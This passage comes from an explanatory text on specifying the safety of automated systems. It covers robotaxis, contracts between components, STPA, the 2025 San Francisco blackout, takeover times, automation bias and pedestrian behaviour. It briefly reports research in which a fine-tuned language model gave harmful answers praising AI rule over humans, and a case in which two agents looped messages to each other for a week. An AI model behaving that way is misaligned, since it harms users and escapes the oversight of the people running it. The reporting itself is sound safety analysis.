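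The opposite error is more dangerous because it triggers no alarm. Hawkins and colleagues mention a tumour-detection system whose developers had enough scans only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. A patient of 55 is outside that ODD, but the scan may look much like one from a patient of 65, so a detector that compares images may not flag it. Black ice poses a similar problem for a vehicle, since to a camera it can look like an ordinary wet road, and the training data contain thousands of wet roads. The hospital software can simply read the patient's age from the record and refuse the scan. The vehicle has no such record for friction. It can use air temperature as a proxy and keep a margin, or it can brake gently to measure the grip, though it can detect ice this way only once it is already on it.

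## Specifying how the system works with other technical systems

An automated vehicle also depends on other machines. Its perception software feeds its planner, a control centre answers its requests by radio, and other automated vehicles use the same junctions. Engineers can specify and test each of these separately, but even if each one passes, the combination can still hurt someone.

### Emergent behaviour and feature interaction

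Suppose two delivery robots meet in an office corridor that is too narrow for both. Each follows a sensible rule, which is to stop when something blocks its way and wait for the obstacle to move. Both robots therefore wait forever, and nobody can get past them. Testing one robot with a person standing in its way would not have revealed this problem, because the rule works well when the person moves.

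The deadlock is an emergent behaviour in the sense that it comes from the two robots together, not from either one alone. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use a stricter definition, under which nobody could predict the behaviour even if they knew the parts and their interactions. The deadlock doesn't meet that definition, since anyone who draws both robots on one sheet of paper can see the problem. Many other failures that people call emergent are probably predictable in the same way. The paper also uses the term "systemic failure" for any system-level failure that comes from interactions among components or with the environment, which covers both predictable and unpredictable cases.

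They argue that two traditional methods of analysis are no longer sufficient for such failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers consider how each component could fail and trace the consequences up through the system. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work back to the faults that could have caused it. Both methods mainly identify parts that break, but no part of either robot is broken.

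Telephone engineers met a version of this difficulty decades ago and named it the feature interaction problem. When a line is busy, call waiting alerts the subscriber to a second caller, while call forwarding sends that caller elsewhere. Each feature works, but a subscriber who has both cannot get both behaviours. Vehicles have similar conflicts. Suppose a pedestrian-protection function holds the vehicle still whenever a person stands directly in front of it, and an emergency-clearance function moves it forward and aside when an ambulance comes up behind. Let P mean that a person is in front, E that an ambulance is behind, and v the vehicle's speed:

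P ⇒ v = 0

E ⇒ v > 0

When P and E are both true, for example when a pedestrian on the crossing hears the siren and stops, no speed satisfies both requirements. Tests of pedestrian protection probably include no ambulance, and tests of emergency clearance probably use an empty road, so neither would reveal the conflict. A vehicle with 30 such functions has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three to check.

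Engineers usually resolve such conflicts with an order of priority. Putting the pedestrian first seems right, but if the pedestrian is waiting for the vehicle to move, neither moves, as in the corridor, and an ambulance is stuck behind the vehicle. Other conflicts don't involve contradictory commands. For example, one vehicle may slow down to see past a parked van, and an automated vehicle behind may treat the slowing vehicle as an obstacle and overtake it across the crossing. Comparing the functions within either vehicle would not reveal this conflict, because it arises between the two vehicles on the road.

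### Contracts between components

Burton and Herd's safety contract for a trained model, with its assumptions A and guarantees G, is an assume-guarantee contract, and engineers can write one for any component. When one component feeds another, engineers have to check that the contracts fit together. Let A₁ and G₁ belong to perception, A₂ and G₂ to the planner, and D to the operating environment. The planner's guarantee holds in operation if

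D ⇒ A₁, G₁ ⇒ A₂

and each component meets its own contract. (If the planner needs anything else from the environment, D has to supply that too.)

At the pedestrian crossing, engineers can start by requiring the planner to guarantee that the vehicle stops before the crossing if a pedestrian is on it or heading for it, then work out what the planner needs to do this. Braking from 50 km/h on a slippery wet road takes about 25 metres. If perception takes 0.3 seconds to report a pedestrian, and the planner and brakes take another 0.2, the vehicle travels 7 metres before it starts to slow down. A₂ must therefore require perception to detect the pedestrian from at least 32 metres away.

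Suppose the perception team can guarantee only 30 metres in rain, provided the lens is clean and nothing hides the pedestrian. Then G₁ does not imply A₂, and the engineers have found a fault before anyone drives the vehicle. They can improve the sensors or lower the speed limit in rain to 48 km/h, at which the vehicle needs just over 29 metres. Contracts also let two suppliers work separately, and each can change the inside of its component as long as its guarantee still holds.

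*The Safety of Autonomy* similarly divides the analysis of this link into two parts. The first identifies errors in the vehicle's model of the world that could lead to a hazardous decision. The second identifies decisions that would be undesirable even if that model were perfect, such as setting off again while a pedestrian is still on the far half of the crossing. Each part produces its own safety requirements, so engineers don't try to correct a bad driving rule by improving the camera.

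### Unsafe control actions

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be software or a person, acts on a process using an internal model of it, and feedback keeps the model up to date. An accident can happen when the model is wrong, even if every part works.

The method has four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, here an injured pedestrian and a vehicle that enters an occupied crossing. They then draw the control structure. Perception sends the planner a list of objects, the planner sends commands to the brakes, and the vehicle's motion changes what the sensors record next. In the third step they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe in four ways:

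| Way in which a command can be unsafe | The planner's braking command at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No braking while a pedestrian steps out |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Hard braking for a shadow, with a motorcycle close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts less than 25 metres from the crossing on a wet road |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Brakes released while a pedestrian is still crossing |

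In the last step, the analysts look for possible causes of each unsafe action. For example, the brakes might release too soon because a pedestrian walks behind a stopped van and disappears from the object list, and the planner treats an empty list as an empty crossing. The analysts then add a requirement that the planner must treat a crossing as occupied for several seconds after losing track of someone there.

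The contract check could easily have missed this scenario. The contract required perception to detect the pedestrian only when nothing hid them, so perception met it. Someone would have had to notice that the planner made no provision for a hidden pedestrian. On the other hand, the finding "braking starts too late" does not show that the sensors are two metres short. Analysing the crossing requires both methods because they find different faults.

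### When a component changes

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) gave engineers the slogan "changing anything changes everything". A learned model mixes all its inputs, so changing one input can alter how much weight the model gives to the rest. Other software may also depend on the outputs the model gave before the change, without anyone having recorded that dependency.

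A more recent experiment with language models found a more far-reaching effect. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful answers, including praise for AI rule over humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none, and a version trained on secure code did not show the effect. The training set was unusual, and the result does not suggest that a routine update to a pedestrian detector would change its behaviour as much. But it does show that narrow training can change behaviour that a developer had no particular reason to retest.

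A much smaller change would be enough to break the link at the crossing. Suppose the contract requires perception to detect a visible pedestrian in 99% of video frames, at ten frames per second, and the planner can tolerate a gap of five frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing any given six frames in a row is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. An update then improves detection for most people, but it misses one pedestrian in a hundred, perhaps those in long rain capes, for the whole time they are in view. Perception still meets the contract because the overall rate is still 99% of frames, but the planner gets no warning of the pedestrians it misses.

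The guarantee covered the average but not how the misses group together, which the planner depended on. Engineers can add a limit on consecutive misses, but another update might change another property that nobody wrote down. STPA doesn't reveal the problem either, because the control diagram is the same after the update and the analysts had already listed "perception does not report the pedestrian" as a cause. The list gives no frequency for this cause, so it doesn't show that a remote possibility has become a common one. A simple precaution is to run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare which people each one misses, as well as how many.

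### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, a junction where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car would also send a request for remote staff to confirm that it could proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and a backlog built up.

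Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars wait until someone answers. Some signals were out by noon, but the requests began to exceed their usual volume markedly only at about 5 p.m., and some cars then stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a category that the regulator defines as stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion and other causes. (The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later hearing, published by SFCTA, has more than 1,500 robotaxis stalling, which seems to confuse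 stops with cars.)

The city's records show the effect on everyone else. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car stopped an ambulance, which reached its call 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The same surge had slowed the hotline that the city needed to get the cars moved. SFMTA acknowledges that it often can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records.

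In Zave and Jackson's terms, the specification, S, required the car to send a request when in doubt and wait. It was adequate only if the domain assumptions, D, included prompt replies. On most days replies were prompt. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo, in a letter to Congress, put the average time between a request and the advice at a matter of seconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way transmission delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Neither figure shows how long a car will wait when hundreds of others are also waiting.

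### Why the queue grew so fast

An invented fleet of 1,000 cars shows how such a queue behaves. Suppose each car sends one request an hour and each reply occupies one member of staff for a minute. The average number of staff at work is

1,000 × 1/60 ≈ 17

The actual number varies from minute to minute. If the requests are independent, its standard deviation is about the square root of the mean, or 4, so a centre with 30 staff will almost always have someone free.

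Now suppose a power cut makes each car send a request every five minutes. The centre needs 1,000 × 1/5 = 200 staff. With only 30, it can answer 30 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only once every 1,000/30 ≈ 33 minutes. In that time, the car drives for four minutes, waits for 28 and spends one receiving its answer. At any moment, about 120 cars are driving, 30 are receiving answers and 850 are standing still, many of them at junctions. Most of the fleet would reach this state within about ten minutes.

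The flaw is the assumption that requests are independent. One car's doubt about a worn lane marking has no bearing on a car across town, but a failed substation gives hundreds of cars the same doubt on the same evening. An average from ordinary days, however carefully measured, contains little information about this. (Redundant sensors have a similar weakness if fog blinds all of them.)

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies disclosed how often their remote staff step in. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. At one minute per reply, the agents could keep up as long as each car sent no more than one request every 43 minutes.

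Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were also blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that staff may then have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. He also speculates that poor handling of the queue of requests could have added to the delay. That seems plausible, because answering requests in order of arrival would waste replies on cars that could not move.

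### Who should have foreseen it

Philip Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025), while Waymo's filing called the circumstances a novel challenge. Koopman's explanation is more convincing, because Waymo itself traced the confirmation rule to its early deployment and was now refining it to match the size of the fleet. A small fleet might have got through the same evening without trouble, so the assumption about prompt replies probably became less safe as the company grew, although nobody had changed the rule. Waymo had also had a warning in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers had to call the hotline five times during an emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response.

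A contract could have exposed the assumption if it had included the request load. It might have guaranteed a reply to 95% of requests within ten seconds, provided that the whole fleet sent no more than 30 a minute. No single car can ensure that this condition holds, so somebody would have had to ask what happens when it doesn't. An STPA diagram with one car and one remote assistant would probably have listed "confirmation arrives too late", but only as a delay for one passenger. The analysts would have had to draw one control centre, hundreds of cars and the surrounding city to find the gridlock.

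The repairs mostly address the shared cause. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the requests. If this cut each car's requests in the invented fleet from one every five minutes to one every 40, the centre would need 25 staff instead of 200, which is within its original capacity. A limit on cars per operator would help less. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* describes a state bill that, as introduced, would set one. The invented centre had one operator for every 33 cars, which was more than enough on a normal day, but it would have needed one for every five when the signals failed.

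California's regulators have specified results for the whole fleet. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and, after an official message, direct their fleets to leave an emergency area within two minutes. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a further rule that penalises companies whose vehicles do so for more than 30 minutes. Regulators can use logs to check whether companies met these requirements. Testing beforehand is harder, because an order to leave makes many cars change their routes at once, which a trial with three cars would not reproduce.

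Another shared cause was heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that it stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a large park, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. A blackout marking would not help a car with an empty battery. Engineers might do better to check whether a single event could make any assumption in D false for the whole fleet.

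### Automated systems that act on each other

One company owned all the cars in San Francisco and could change their rules overnight, but when automated systems belong to different owners, nobody may be able to specify how they behave together. The standard example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. According to the official investigation by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, an automated program was selling 75,000 futures contracts, aiming for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Its designers had in effect treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. Other researchers have disputed how much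 of the crash this program caused, but the feedback shows that a system's own actions can undermine its designers' assumptions about other systems.

Researchers now study similar effects among AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and uses software tools to carry it out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several. It tested 180 configurations on four sets of tasks, using models from three families and keeping the tools and computing budgets the same. Compared with a single agent, errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked in parallel without checking each other, and 4.4 times when they had a central coordinator. Coordination raised performance by 81% on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. On tasks in which each step depends on the one before,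 every arrangement of several agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The study measured task performance rather than accidents, but its results are evidence against the idea that adding more agents makes a system more reliable by default.

In a small experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the driving conventions of different countries and simulated an encounter between them as an emergency vehicle approached. The models failed to clear a path in more than three quarters of cases, compared with about one in twenty for models without the special training, even though each convention works well among drivers who share it. The simulation is far simpler than a street, and the models gave only high-level instructions, so the rates should not be applied to real traffic. The failure is still a feature interaction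 in the telephone engineers' sense, between two vehicles whose makers may never have communicated.

Something like the corridor has also occurred with agents in a less controlled setting. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave language-model agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands, and twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks. In one of the eleven cases they describe, two agents began relaying messages to each other and continued for more than a week. The cases were hand-picked, so we can't tell from them how often such loops occur. Limiting how many messages the agents could exchange without a new instruction from a person would have stopped this loop, but the limit has to count both agents' messages, and a specification written for a single agent may have no place for it.

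## Specifying what operators, users and bystanders will do

The two agents that messaged each other for more than a week needed somebody to notice and stop them. Many safety specifications rely on a person to intervene in this way, often without stating what the person must see, know or do. Assumptions about people are part of D, the domain assumptions in Zave and Jackson's entailment, but they fail in different ways depending on the person's role. An operator watches over the system and takes control when it cannot continue. A user decides when to use it and how far to rely on it. Bystanders, such as pedestrians, encounter the system without having chosen it. One person can have two roles. The owner of a car that drives itself on the motorway is a user when she switches the system on, and becomes an operator when it prompts her to take over.

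### The tasks that automation leaves to operators

Engineers often automate a task because they consider people slow and unreliable, then leave people whatever they could not automate. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that automation has made them less ready to do. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from flight decks.

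Her argument begins with manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings around the target. This skill fades without practice, so a good operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. He will take over only when something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

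The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time and must decide with very little information.

Bainbridge thought it humanly impossible for an operator to watch an automated system the whole time. She cited experiments from around 1950 in which even motivated people could not keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She puts this strongly, since people in such experiments miss more signals as time passes but don't miss all of them. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The safety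 driver in Tempe had the same monitoring task on a public road.

Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge whether a computer's decisions are right. The computer makes decisions faster and uses more variables than the operator can, so the operator can only check whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is odd to rely on human judgement as the check. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a lane-keeping system may steer against the pull of a tyre that is losing air, so the driver learns of the puncture only when the system can no longer hold the car straight. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

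Her remedies included a period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shut-down wherever this is simple and cheap. She considered a reliable automatic response necessary for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She also concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on training, which is a drawback for companies that automate to save on staff.

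Operators can prevent failures as well as cause them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training, procedures and automation would seldom succeed without variation in how people work, though safety specialists tend to treat that variation as a liability. Bainbridge had similarly noticed that companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. A specification that reduces the operator to a list of prescribed responses may therefore remove the ability the company kept a person there to provide.

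### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

Most specifications do not quantify the assumption that "the operator will take over". *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems, specifies the timing. The regulation applies at speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and continues to drive. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a standstill. The manoeuvre may start no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began, except in a severe failure, when it may start at once.

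At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres per second, so in ten seconds it covers 361 metres. The regulation then has the car aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which takes another

36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

The car can therefore travel 524 metres between the first warning and stopping. At 60 km/h, the limit in the first version of the regulation, it can travel 201 metres.

For an event known in advance, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway, the system has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop beforehand if nobody responds. But if the sensors recognise unexpected roadworks from 200 metres away, a car that keeps its speed will reach them in about 5.5 seconds, before the driver's ten seconds to take over are up. The driver may still be putting down a book, so the system has to slow down or brake for the roadworks itself. The regulation requires it to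 manage all situations while it is active.

These figures come from the text of March 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises a supplement on lane changes and the system's state after the engine starts, and mentions no change to the ten seconds. A Council of the EU paper lists the regulation among many that the UN forum might amend in June 2026, so anyone who writes these times into a specification should check the latest version.

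### How long drivers take

Ten seconds is more than most drivers need to take back control, but it is not enough for all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control on a motorway at about 113 km/h, with no emergency ahead. When they had nothing else to do, they took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5. When they had been reading, the median was about 6 seconds and the slowest took 21.

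Other experiments have produced much shorter times. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of 2.7 seconds. The averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. Many experiments present an urgent situation, so their short times show how fast people can react when they must, but are poor evidence of how long a driver will take when the road is empty and they decide to finish reading first.

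An average is also the wrong statistic for this purpose. Suppose the specification assumes that at most one driver in a hundred takes longer than ten seconds. If exactly one in a hundred did, a study with 26 drivers would have a 77% chance of including none of these slow drivers (0.99²⁶ ≈ 0.77), and it would need about 300 drivers for a 95% chance of including at least one. Most simulator studies are far smaller, and their participants know someone is observing them.

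In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to Manual*, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after resuming control. This fits Bainbridge's point that operators need time to get a feel for the process. In a log of takeover times, a four-second takeover would look like a success even if the driver then drifted towards the next lane.

Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available. It has to find at least two signs of this within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it gives a warning and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, issues a transition demand. Taken to their limits, these periods add up to

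30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds

in which a car at 130 km/h covers almost two kilometres before it begins to stop for a driver who has fallen asleep. A manufacturer can use shorter intervals. But blinking shows only that the driver is awake, and a driver who is awake may have no idea that a motorcycle is coming up on the left.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, sensibly warned against underestimating what supervision demands of people and against transferring responsibility to them while an automated system is driving.

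### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX contained no machine learning, and Boeing had written down what it expected of the pilots. A function called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one of two such sensors at a time. In October 2018 off Indonesia and in March 2019 in Ethiopia, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The accidents killed 346 people.

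Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it and, if it continued, use an existing procedure to switch off the electric trim. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Committee of the US House of Representatives, internal Boeing documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and stated that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012.

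The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumption in a separate report in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' responses by simulating only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor failure that would cause it. That failure also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots in the accidents had to work out which of these signs mattered, and Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe MCAS before the first crash. The four seconds may well have been a fair measurement of what happened in the simulator, but the test left out the triggering condition.

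The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. That crew, which had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and completed the flight. The assumption that pilots will respond correctly therefore held for only the first of the two crews, and an engineer cannot express that variation by writing a single reaction time into D.

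Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, acts only once per event and lets the pilots counter it by pulling on the column. The US regulator also required simulator training. The software changes seem more important because they make safety depend less on pilots reacting quickly and correctly, whereas training only makes such a reaction more likely and its effect fades over time.

### Users who rely on a system too much or too little

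Users of an advisory system don't have to react within seconds, and its developers expect them to use their judgement to accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this on 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%. The radiologists may have been less careful because no real patient depended on these readings, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

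Over-reliance can be a reasonable response to rare errors. Suppose that a system gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 cases and that a proper check takes two minutes. A doctor who checks every case will spend, on average, about 33 hours for each error she finds. After several months without finding one, she may reasonably decide that her time is better spent with patients, and her reason to skip the checks grows stronger as the system improves. A programmer who has to approve each command before an AI agent runs it is in a similar position. After two hundred harmless commands, he is unlikely to read the next one closely, and developers who include an "always allow" button should expect him to press it.

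Users can also rely on a system too little and lose its safety benefit. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She attributed this partly to the operators' pride in their skill and their confidence that they could take over. Too many false alarms can also lead to under-use, since staff who keep finding nothing wrong stop responding. Measures against over-reliance may make under-use worse. For example, if developers add warnings to keep users alert, users may come to ignore all of them.

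ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the developers did not intend but could have predicted from how people behave. For example, some drivers have attached weights to their steering wheels so that a driver-assistance system would register hands on the wheel. This was easy to foresee, because the system checked for force on the wheel and drivers found the reminders to hold it annoying.

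Regulation 157 contains several precautions of this kind. The system starts only if the driver is seated and belted, and unbuckling triggers a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. During a transition demand, the car's own screens must stop showing anything unrelated to driving, though the rule doesn't cover a phone in the driver's hand. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start, which makes it less convenient to ignore the demand and let the car stop. The manufacturer can find out whether these measures work only by observing drivers.

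### Doctors before and after routine AI use

Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade may also apply in medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. They compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. For each period, they measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

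Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop can't be attributed to beginners who had never learned to manage alone.

The study was observational, and other things may have changed at the same time. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in the second period, including 734 with the software. Doctors with almost twice as many patients may have been more tired or hurried, and the mix of patients may have differed. With the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is lower than their rate without it before the introduction. If the software helps at all, something other than skill loss probably lowered the rates in the second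 period, although chance could account for a difference of this size. Three months also seems a short time for experts to lose a skill, but they could easily have fallen out of the habit of searching every fold. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to work without the software for several months would give better evidence.

The study matters for writing specifications even if the cause of its result remains uncertain. A hospital is likely to assume that if the software fails, its doctors will work as well as they did before it was introduced. The safety argument depends partly on that assumption whenever the fallback is to continue without the system. Given these figures, the hospital should measure how well its doctors work without the software.

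### The dilemma of advisory systems

If clinicians stop questioning the sepsis adviser, its advice effectively becomes the decision. But Burton and colleagues point out that the system is less useful if clinicians form their own opinion in every case.

A simple calculation shows where the dilemma holds. Suppose a yes-or-no decision in which the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the doctor, working alone, in 10%, and suppose their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 0.5% of cases. They disagree in

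0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%

of cases. A doctor who always accepts the advice has an error rate of 5%. One who first decides alone and then resolves every disagreement correctly has an error rate of 0.5%, a tenfold improvement, but she has saved no time at all. If she resolves disagreements no better than by tossing a coin, the rate is 0.5% + 7% = 7.5%, and the patients would have been better off if she had followed the machine.

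An independent opinion therefore saves little time but can make decisions much safer, provided that the doctor can tell who is right when she and the system disagree. Assuming independent errors is also optimistic, because a doctor who has already seen the recommendation tends to share its errors, as happened with the mammograms, and a system trained on doctors' past decisions may share theirs. Bainbridge cites an early experiment in which computer advice made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

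Hospitals can reduce the problem, for instance, by having doctors record their own view before they see the recommendation, but only for decisions where an error would be serious. For other decisions, the hospital can state openly that the system decides and require evidence suited to that role. This is uncomfortable to write down, but it is more accurate than calling the system "advisory" if doctors accept 99% of its recommendations within a few seconds.

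### Pedestrians who learn that the car will stop

Operators can be trained, and users can at least read a manual. Bystanders have received no instructions and agreed to nothing, so a specification can't give them duties beyond those in law or custom. It has to rely on predictions of what they will do, and they may change their behaviour once they know the system.

Adam Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, describes a pedestrian and a driver at a crossing as players in a game of chicken. Both would like to go first, and both would suffer from a collision, the pedestrian far more. In a simplified version, let b be what the pedestrian gains by not waiting, h the harm from a collision and q the probability that the vehicle fails to stop. The pedestrian steps out if

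b > q × h

Suppose the harm to a pedestrian of being hit is 10,000 times the gain from crossing without waiting. If one driver in a hundred fails to stop, the expected harm is 100 times the gain, and the pedestrian waits. If an automated vehicle fails to stop once in a million times, the expected harm is a hundredth of the gain, and the pedestrian crosses. Pedestrians are therefore less likely to wait for the safer vehicle. Millard-Ball expected that pedestrians could then act with impunity and that automated cars would be slow in busy districts. Cities might respond with fences or stricter enforcement, and some people might keep driving themselves because pedestrians would still have reason to wait for a human driver.

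This is a model, not an observation of pedestrians. Real people also follow habit and manners, and they may distrust a machine more than its record justifies. And no car can stop within its braking distance, however reliable its software. Still, some people exploit how cautiously automated cars drive. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which kept the cars still until somebody removed them.

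The adaptation can undermine a safety claim that was sound at release. Suppose a fleet meets a million pedestrians a day at crossings, 5% of them step out at short notice, and the cars fail to stop for one in ten million of that 5%. The fleet then hits someone about every 200 days. If people learn to trust the cars and the share who step out rises to 25%, the interval falls to about 40 days, with no change to the software, the cars or the streets.

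The habit can also harm people who never meet a malfunctioning robotaxi. A pedestrian who has learned to step out in front of automated cars may step out in front of a similar car driven by a distracted human. A distinctive light on automated cars would help pedestrians tell the two apart, but it would also show them which cars they can safely cut off.

### The planner that never finds a safe path

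The opposite error is to assume that bystanders might do anything. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres per second can be anywhere within 4.2 metres after three seconds. If she is standing in the middle of a road seven metres wide, she could reach any point across its width in that time. A planner that accepts only paths certain to be clear will find none, and the car will stop for as long as she stands there.

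Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. They argued that predicting each person's movement more accurately would not be enough in a dense crowd. Even if the robot knew exactly where everybody would walk if it weren't there, it might find no gap to pass through. People get through crowds because each makes a little room for the others, so the robot has to predict how people will respond to its own movements.

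Trautman and colleagues later tested this in 488 runs with a robot in a university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner, which performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. But a cafeteria robot moves slowly and is easy for visitors to see. If a car's planner relies on people making room, that adds a new assumption to D, and a child, or a blind person who does not hear the electric motor, may not make room.

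A reasonable compromise is for a car to rely on other people's cooperation to make progress, but never to avoid a collision. At 10 km/h, with half a second before the brakes act, a car needs about 2.4 metres to stop even on a slippery wet road. It can edge forward to signal that it is about to go and still stop before reaching a pedestrian who doesn't react. This works at low speed and in clear view. At 50 km/h, hardly any city street would leave enough room for a car to avoid collisions without relying at all on the cooperation of people on the pavement.

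### Emergency crews

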